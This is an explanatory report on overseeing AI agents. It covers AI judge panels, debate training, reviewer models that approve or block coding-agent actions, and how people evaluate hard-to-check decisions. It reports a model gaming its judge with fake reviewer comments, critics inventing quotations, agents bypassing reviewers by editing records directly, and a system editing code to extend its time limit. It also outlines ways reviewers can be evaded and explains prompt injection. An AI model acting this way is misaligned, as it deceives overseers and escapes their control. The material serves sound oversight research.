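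Copies of the same judge offer little protection against error. Carro and colleagues set up panels of AI judges and instructed some of them to start from a false belief. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy. Discussion mostly pulled judges towards the majority. In three-judge panels, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

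Mixed panels did better. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that combined different models. The judges in these panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped.

The best single judge may be nearly as good as a jury. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether answers are right. The best three-model jury scored 89.61%, and the best single model scored 89.55%. The top judges shared most of their mistakes. When judges debated among themselves, no group beat its strongest member. For a routine check, one good judge is therefore about as accurate as a jury and takes less compute.

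### Letting the AIs settle their disagreement

Two AIs that disagree could also try to work out together which of them is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AIs look for the *crux* of their disagreement, the premise or step it depends on. Either AI could change its answer, and a weaker AI judged the result. The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions where the two AIs had given different answers and one was right.

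| What the weak judge saw | Judge right |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two AIs | 57.0% |
| A joint attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The fixed debates therefore gave these weak judges almost no help, and separate arguments without any exchange worked better.

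The success of the joint approach had little to do with judging. The two AIs nearly always reached agreement, and the judge accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. If they agreed on a wrong answer, the judge almost always accepted it too. Always following whichever AI was more accurate on the test would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the joint approach. (A shop would need past results to know which AI that was.)

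Jiang and colleagues assume that both AIs are honestly looking for the right answer. Two AIs that both wanted to keep refund costs down could agree to refuse a refund while appearing sincere. The joint approach therefore suits a shop that trusts its AIs' motives but doubts their accuracy. If the shop doubts their motives, it needs a critic with a reason to object.

### Training with debate

Developers can also train an AI by rewarding answers that a judge accepts. The AI may then learn to get its answers accepted without getting better at the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge.

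Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments into its solutions, disguised as remarks by the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Kenton and colleagues then rewarded a critic for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. The model's accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, which matters more than the two extra points because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

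The critic did not learn to advise the judge honestly, however. Late in training, it rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when instructed to, because objecting brought more reward. When the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the other side had misread the problem. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words restrained the critic but left it less room to explain subtle errors.

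Letting the first side reply helped the weak judge but made no difference with the normal one. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that replies add little when the judge can check a critique itself. A reply is most useful when the critic might be bluffing and the judge would otherwise believe the critique.

Training doesn't always stop the critic from misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the model's accuracy improved but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. A shop should therefore ask how the developer trained a critic before treating its objections as impartial advice.

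### When the AIs are far abler than the judge

A critic that is more capable than the judge can offer more help, but the judge is less able to check what it says. Debate may therefore help most when the gap in capability is moderate. Carro and colleagues interpret Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' 2024 results this way, because debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when the judge and debaters were the same model.

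In Engels's study, described earlier, debate gave the weaker overseer a better chance of success than the other three games did at any given gap in strength. But the overseer's chances fell in all four games as the overseen AI became stronger.

The gap between the judge and the debaters depends on the point in dispute as well as on the AIs. A shop assistant can check a quotation from a message however capable the AI that supplies it, but may be unable to check even a mediocre AI's claim about how a polymer ages. Debaters should therefore support each claim with something the judge can open, measure or run.

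### When to believe a critic, check its claim or abstain

Suppose a critic reviews the refund agent's 1,000 decisions, of which 80 are wrong. It objects to 60 of the wrong decisions and to 92 of the 920 right ones, so only 60 of its 152 objections (39%) are justified. These figures are invented, but they show why even a fairly good critic needs checking.

| What the judge does | Errors left |
|---|---|
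| Ignores the critic | 80 |
| Overturns every decision the critic objects to | 112 |
| Checks each objection and settles 90% of them correctly | 35 |

An overseer should accept a critic's objections without checking them only if the critic's record justifies it or a false alarm does little harm. Here, acting on every objection makes sense only if a wrongful acceptance does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a wrongful override (92/60). This is easily true when the critic objects to deleting an account and the shop can postpone the deletion for a day. The shop should also measure how often the critic misses bad decisions, since 20 of the 848 decisions it didn't object to in this example were wrong.

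When a critic points to something the judge can examine, the judge should check it rather than ask which AI sounds more convincing. The judge can open the message and look for the quoted words, or run the program on the input that supposedly breaks it. Before relying on a critic, the shop can run Elasky and colleagues' two tests on past decisions whose right answers it knows. The first tests whether the critic beats the judge working alone, and the second tests whether the judge really examines the critic's objections. Adding a few false objections would reveal a judge who accepts them all.

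Sometimes an AI agent makes a claim that would take too long to check in full, such as that every entry in a large batch of refund records is accurate. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out how many checks justify accepting such a claim. The judge picks checks at random, so a false claim has a known chance of failing however cleverly the AI argues. The judge rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out.

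The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q*, where *q* is the highest chance that a false claim would pass. The judge accepts once the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the risk of wrongly accepting a claim that the shop will tolerate. Suppose the shop wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a batch in which at least a quarter of the entries are false. Such a batch passes each check at most 75% of the time, so each pass multiplies the evidence by 4/3. The evidence has to reach 20, which takes 11 passed checks.

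People also make mistakes when they check. If the judge gets each check right only 90% of the time, the shop needs 12 checks. The method then guarantees only a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that a fully accurate batch gets through, because one mistake by the judge can cause it to be rejected. If the judge is right 99% of the time, 11 checks are enough and the guaranteed chance rises to 90%. Making each check easier therefore helps more than adding checks.

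Random checks are a poor way to find a single flaw. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and might break only one, the formula shows that the organiser would need 299 random checks to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%, so it would be better to check all 100 once.

A judge should abstain when the verdict depends on something they can't check, or when they are still unsure after the debate. In Carro and colleagues' data, people were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Confidence is a less useful guide when the judge has heard only one side, because this format, called consultancy, made people more confident but not more accurate.

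A judge who abstains should pass the case to someone who can check the disputed point. The shop also needs a rule for what happens until that check is done, such as letting an ordinary refund decision stand but postponing an account deletion.

A more expert judge may not help if both sides' facts hold up and they disagree only about how to weigh them, as with a pole that broke in a 35 mph wind. The debate has then shown that the refusal was a judgment call, and under reasonableness review the judge should let it stand.

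## Approving or blocking an agent's actions while it works

An overseer can take time to decide on a refund, because the shop can still pay the customer next week. But an overseer who reviews a database deletion after the agent has carried it out is too late to stop it. Some systems therefore check actions just before the agent takes them. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands.

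The simplest check is an *approval prompt*. The agent pauses, shows the user a proposed command, and waits for permission. A long task can produce dozens or hundreds of prompts, and users start approving them without paying close attention, which is called *approval fatigue*. Alternatively, another AI, called a reviewer model, can decide. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has one in its auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex has one called Auto-review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan, so many users rely on a reviewer model without having chosen to.

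### The standard a reviewer model applies

Suppose the outdoor shop's programmer tells a coding agent to "clear out the old test orders", and the agent prepares a command that would delete 312 orders. A reviewer model assesses whether the user authorised the deletion and how much harm it could do. It doesn't consider whether archiving the orders would be wiser, though a colleague might.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI's reviewer should block actions that could do serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as exposing secrets or deleting data. The reviewer also considers what the user wants, and approves some risky actions the user explicitly requested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar test with more than twenty rules about what to block. Anything the agent chose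 on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise the agent to fix anything.

Like the bad-faith check, this standard tests whether the agent stayed within its authority, but it also tests for harm and doesn't test for dishonesty. It is more lenient than reasonableness review because a foolish change can pass if the user authorised it and can easily undo it.

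The user's authorisation strongly influences whether an action is approved. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, found that Claude Code's auto mode allowed every action the researchers tried when the instruction came in the user's own message. But some prohibitions apply even when the user authorises the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the reviewer should never approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside party. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

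An absolute prohibition makes sense when a wrong approval could be disastrous and a wrong block delays the user by only a minute. Some rules don't need an AI to apply them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### What the reviewer sees

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
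|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Reading files, and editing files inside the project | Anything inside the *sandbox*, a restricted area where the agent can work freely |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's commands | The same, plus the results of commands and the agent's visible updates |
| When automatic review stops | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 blocks in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

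Neither reviewer sees the agent's private reasoning. Anthropic also hides the agent's messages, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user had already implicitly approved the action. The monitor described earlier made this kind of mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's talk of a simulation. Anthropic hides the results of commands because they may include web pages or files in which an attacker has planted instructions, a trick called *prompt injection*.

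In Anthropic's tests of other arrangements, a reviewer that saw the agent's messages and command results was worse at catching actions that went too far. A reviewer that saw only the commands caught the most dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Hiding information from the reviewer makes some actions harder to judge. If a command cancels "job abc123", Anthropic's reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since let the reviewer see a few relevant facts, such as whether the agent is sending code to a public location. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says its reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does.

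Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage reasons about the flagged actions. In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Because there were so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

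A blocked agent learns why and can try a safer approach, so a mistaken block often leads to one retry rather than ending the task. Both companies tell the agent not to work around the block. Repeated blocks suggest that the agent is pushing for something it shouldn't do, or that the reviewer has misunderstood the task. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user for approval, or shuts down if no user is present.

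### People against a reviewer model

In August 2026, Anthropic compared the reviewer with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

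The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed. Blocking every command that either one rejected would have caught 943, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the timing at random, so differences between testers who had seen many prompts and those who had seen few may explain part of the drop. Fatigue is at most part of the problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

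Anthropic also found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The approval rate is hard to interpret by itself, since most commands are harmless and OpenAI's reviewer also approves about 99% of what it sees. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because the plan is dangerous. Still, the difference is some evidence that people exercise more judgment when they can see what the agent is trying to achieve than when they see one command at a time.

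The study probably understates how well people would do in their own jobs. Testers worked in a test environment, where a disaster would have had no consequences for them, and each saw only one planted command, so the results reveal little about how any individual would do over time. The comparison also counts only catches, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the result, though, because only 0.4% of ordinary actions were blocked in the earlier test. Anthropic was also studying its own product and had a commercial interest in a result that supported making auto mode the default.

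Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI graded the harm.

Without a reviewer model, many users would realistically have no review at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and someone who reads every command carefully may do better than either the testers or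 the reviewer model.

### What happened to 10,000 actions at OpenAI

Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI in April 2026.

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so needed no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Went to the reviewer, which denied them | 7 |

The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot "illustrative" and note that the proportions depend on the work and the settings.

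The snapshot shows how much interruption the reviewer prevents, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To estimate safety, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on artificial cases. It denied 90.3% of the cases where an agent overreached, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. Overreach may be easier to recognise in artificial cases than in real ones, because whoever writes an artificial case has a particular offence in mind.

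The seven denials are also hard to interpret. In another sample, the reviewer denied 0.9% of actions that users had approved. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of any 720 actions, even if users would have approved them all. Those denials might have been needless interruptions, or they might have blocked dangerous actions that tired users would have let through, and users' approvals are a poor guide to which.

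An agent could also get past the reviewer by doing harm inside the sandbox without asking for review, or by hiding its purpose behind an innocent-looking request. Trębacz and colleagues therefore say that people shouldn't rely on Auto-review to stop an AI that is deliberately deceiving its users.

### When nobody has said what the agent may touch

Auto mode did much worse in a test that made the limits of the agent's authority unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old versions of code, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Some requests named the exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

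The agent attempted 142 actions that affected something the researchers did not count as authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%). The reviewer never saw 51 of those 115. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a file or cancelling a job, it often edited the project's records directly, and auto mode lets such edits through unreviewed. Of the 91 unauthorised actions the reviewer did see, it allowed 64 (70%). It also blocked 32% of the authorised actions it saw.

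These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which came from cases in ordinary work where agents had gone too far. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. An AI also labelled the actions, though a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with a third agent, Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They did not block unauthorised actions more often than authorised ones by a larger margin than chance could explain.

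The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had found. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments but didn't say whose. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, so deleting a colleague's counted as unauthorised.

In the shop, the command to delete 312 test orders might remove 40 that a colleague still needs. The reviewer can see that deletion is dangerous, but the command doesn't show whether "the old test orders" meant everyone's or only the programmer's. Whether to approve it depends on who owns the orders, what the shop normally allows and what the programmer meant. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of authority in business settings, illustrates this with two versions of each task. In 140 of its 142 tasks, the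 starting text is identical in both versions, but the right decision differs. An AI that reads only that text can do no better than guess, so it has to investigate the situation.

Many of the "misses" in these tests are therefore judgment calls. A competent person who saw only the request might have allowed the same actions. Approval still isn't the right response, because the colleague still loses 40 orders. When an action is hard to undo and the request could mean two things, the reviewer should have the agent ask the user.

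Yang and colleagues next added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, such as only the user's files in a certain area. They had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

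(The "before" figures come from a repeat run. Claude Code's differs noticeably from the 54% above because it rests on only 24 actions.)

Clearer authority reduced both misses and wrongful blocks, whereas a stricter threshold usually reduces misses but increases wrongful blocks. A more capable reviewer model did not have the same effect. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer such a model, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and the system treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

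The agents themselves improved even more, proposing no unauthorised actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the added sentence. But the sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A team that writes its own will leave things out, and nobody has tested how well reviewers handle incomplete instructions.

Stating the limits also exposed a weakness in the standard, which lets the reviewer weigh authority against harm. In one run, Codex's reviewer recognised that 30 medium-risk actions were poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because the harm would be small or reversible. If a user has forbidden something, the reviewer should block it even when it would do little harm. An organisation that wants this should make it an explicit rule.

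### Approving code changes

A reviewer model can also decide whether a finished piece of code is safe enough to use. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes to Meta's software without a human reviewer. Code changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that people reviewed within a day was shrinking.

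For code written by AI, RADAR works roughly as follows.

1. It excludes sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting, and sources of changes that Meta hasn't approved.
2. A statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Only changes below a set threshold continue.
3. An AI reads the code. It approves the change only if every part belongs to a list of safe types, such as removing unused code, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
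4. The change takes effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails a check goes to a human reviewer. Some automated sources must also have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and had few changes reversed. RADAR might therefore accept code from one source but not identical code from another with a worse record. This resembles Caputo's proposal that agencies should earn deference through audits, except that Meta tracks each source's results continuously.

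RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and put more than 331,000 into use. The changes it reviewed were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. These figures show that Meta can find many changes that are safe to approve automatically, but RADAR selects easy cases, so they don't show that it reviews code better than people do.

The selection effect could be very large. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Even without any AI review, the flagged changes would then cause incidents about 13 times as often as the rest. To measure what the AI reviewer adds, Meta could randomly send some eligible changes to human reviewers instead.

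The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", which can't be right as written because time can't fall by more than 100%. The reported 35% cut in time spent waiting for and undergoing review is more plausible, but it also comes from a comparison without random assignment.

OpenAI uses an AI code reviewer to advise people instead of replacing them. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose to let the reviewer miss some errors so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a reviewer that raises too many. A comment is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. If a correct comment saves an hour, checking takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten, the reviewer should comment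 when it is more than about 21% sure it is right.

Programmers changed their code in response to 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. These rates suggest that many comments were useful, but they don't measure how many errors the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review with no comments as a guarantee. That would be especially risky with a reviewer designed to stay quiet when unsure.

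### Can more human review make a system less safe?

If people become less reliable with each action they review, sending them more actions may let more dangerous ones through. In the simulation described earlier, Turan's reviewer was perfect for the first 25 actions, then lost 2 percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. Doubling the reviewer's capacity to 50 actions raised the safest share of actions to send to the reviewer from 64% to 72%.

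An attacker could exploit a reviewer who tires by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to a person let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent only 26% kept the attacker out until there were about 100 harmless actions, after which the person tired too.

Anthropic's testers provide some evidence that people catch fewer dangerous actions as they review more, but these testers caught only 17% even at the start. As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a guard flags 20, including 8 of the dangerous ones. A person who reviews only those 20 and catches 17% of the dangerous ones stops 1.4 on average. A person who reviews all 200, catching 17% in the first 50 and 5% after that, stops only 0.8. Fewer prompts work better, but the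 person misses most of the dangerous actions either way. Blocking all 20 would stop 8 dangerous actions, but also 12 harmless ones.

This argument supports showing people fewer prompts, but it doesn't establish that people can't review well. Anthropic tested ordinary approval prompts, and a better interface might have produced a different result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that today's agents give overseers too little help, and that overseeing them wears down the attention and skill the job requires. They propose changes to both the software and the workplace:

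- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it as a whole, so that the person can judge related actions together.
- At important moments, the software asks what assumption an approval depends on.
- Automatic checks handle anything that doesn't need judgment.
- Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- Nobody oversees an agent if they benefit from its work being approved.

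Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which may make later users even less careful.

Passi and Singh make a related argument in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. Without those conditions, an approval button mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. They cite an AI research system from the company Sakana AI that tried to edit the code to extend its time limit when some experiments ran over. A user who saw only a request to edit a file might easily have approved it.

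Some of these proposals have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike software that makes them think harder, and that tracking how long people spend on each approval is a form of workplace surveillance. They also accept that better tools aren't enough if managers reward speed. Neither paper tests whether its full set of proposals would raise the 13.6% catch rate, so the support for them comes from earlier research and observation.

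The best support for their view comes from the studies of reviewer models. Users who approved nearly every command rejected 39% of plans, and one clear sentence about authority prevented more unauthorised actions than a stronger reviewer did. So the shop's programmer would do better to spend two minutes stating which test orders the agent may delete and checking its plan than to approve 50 commands one by one. A reviewer model can check each command against those limits and refer any deletion that might fall outside them to the programmer.

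## Reviewing decisions whose quality is hard to check

Suppose the outdoor shop's owner asks an agent how to invest $80,000, and it recommends starting a bike-hire business instead of stocking more tents. The owner won't know for two or three years whether the business makes money. Even then, the result could depend more on luck, such as a wet summer or a new cycle path, than on the quality of the advice, and the owner will never know how the extra tents would have sold.

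It is hard to check whether a research project is worth pursuing or whether a new AI system is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues call the hardest cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, but it can still be easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can check whether a photograph contains a bus, even though few people could define exactly what makes something look like one.

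Most of the methods described so far need an answer key to measure an agent's accuracy, set a routing threshold or plant errors. An overseer without one has to find other grounds for trusting a decision.

### Judging the decision or judging how it was made

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *output-focused evaluation*, which examines the work itself, from *process-focused evaluation*, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by reading it, but someone who can't follow the mathematics can ask who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it.

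Most evaluation mixes the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have made it up. The same story from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. How much an overseer can learn from a good-looking plan therefore depends on what they know about the agent that wrote it.

The less an overseer can tell from the output, the more they have to judge the process that produced it. The shop's owner can check the sums in the bike-hire plan and phone the supplier. Beyond that, they have to check how the agent's earlier forecasts turned out, whether it seriously considered the tents, and whether it makes the same recommendation when the options are given in a different order.

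There are two main kinds of evidence about the process behind an AI's decisions. One comes from studying how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. If people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. Success there is some evidence that it would also do well on level 3. The other comes from using tools to examine the AI's reasoning or internal activity and find out what it is trying to do. Carlsmith warns that an AI that deliberately misleads its testers could make the first kind of evidence unreliable, and perhaps the second.

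The first method also has a gap that doesn't depend on deception. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm that good performance carries over to level 3 without a way to mark level 3. They suggest practising on substitutes, such as problems that an expert can mark but the overseer can't, or research that people finished after the AI's training data ends. These substitutes can show whether a method of oversight works on questions that are hard for the overseer, but not whether it works on questions that are hard for everyone.

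### Where AI judgment is good and where it is poor

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds. In "number-go-up" work, a measurement shows whether things improved. In normal science, people have to interpret results, but experiments and mathematics constrain their interpretations. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to rely on reasoning, and their record of reaching agreement is much worse.

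AI already does well at the first kind. *TasteVal* (2026), from P-Zero Research, gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks and measured how much computing they needed to reach a human expert's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

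Both studies had a score that showed whether an idea had worked, but nobody has such a score when choosing which question deserves a year of work.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of choice. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues turned the clearest preferences into 92 pairs of proposals and asked AI models which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

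The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would score 77%. No other model did clearly better than chance. Fable 5 may have been partly lucky, since the best of 19 models guessing independently would reach about 60% a little under half the time. But its score rose from 48% to 60% with more effort, and by the same amount in a second version of the test, which suggests some real ability.

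Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

The human figure needs care too, because it applies only to unusually clear cases.

| Preferences compared | How often other researchers agreed |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
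| The 92 pairs in the test, which also had to differ by at least 2 points out of 5 | 77% |

For a typical pair of proposals, one experienced researcher's preference predicted another's barely better than chance. So if an agent picks one research project and the overseer would have picked another, the disagreement is almost no evidence that the agent chose badly.

A commenter on *TASTE*'s online announcement objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More time might well raise both scores. But many real reviews are just as hurried, so the low agreement is still a useful warning.

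Some of the models' mistakes are easy to guard against. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Anyone using an AI to compare proposals should run each comparison in both orders and leave out background that shouldn't affect the choice.

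*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals lower. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success, so a reviewer who judges by polish will overrate the AI proposals. AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests the models weren't finding good directions that people had missed.

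The same weakness appears when agents carry out whole projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. A second AI system failed in similar ways. Two questions is a small sample, and researchers may judge other people's work on their own questions harshly, but the pattern fits the other studies.

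In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when graded by the standards Epoch applies to people. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

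No model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, even with an average of 82%. An agent can get most of a report right and still miss the finding that matters. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking an agent whether its report is good enough is a poor check. But Fable's rapid gain suggests that these results could soon be out of date, so an overseer should look for newer results before relying on these.

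### When the agent learns from the verdicts

Developers often train agents on reviewers' verdicts, so that the agents produce more of what reviewers approved. The level of review then affects how the agents behave later, as well as which decisions stand.

Suppose the shop's owner reviews 100 of the agent's business plans and approves those that look reasonable. Sixty plans are sound and 40 have serious flaws. The owner spots the flaws in 30 plans and approves the other 70, 10 of which are flawed. The agent then learns to produce only plans like the 70 that the owner approved.

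If the mix stays the same, the share of flawed plans falls from two in five to one in seven. But the owner now approves every plan, because the remaining flaws are all of the kind that the owner misses. The 100% approval rate therefore makes the agent look excellent even though some of its plans are still flawed.

With further training, the share of flawed plans could rise again while the approval rate stays at 100%, because a plan with a well-hidden flaw earns the same approval as a sound one and may be easier to write. Training a critic to object, as in the debate experiments, can delay this but doesn't reliably prevent it.

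Using an AI to give the verdicts doesn't solve the problem. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one user's impression and doesn't establish how the model came to behave this way, but it fits the model's poor results on TASTE and at Epoch.

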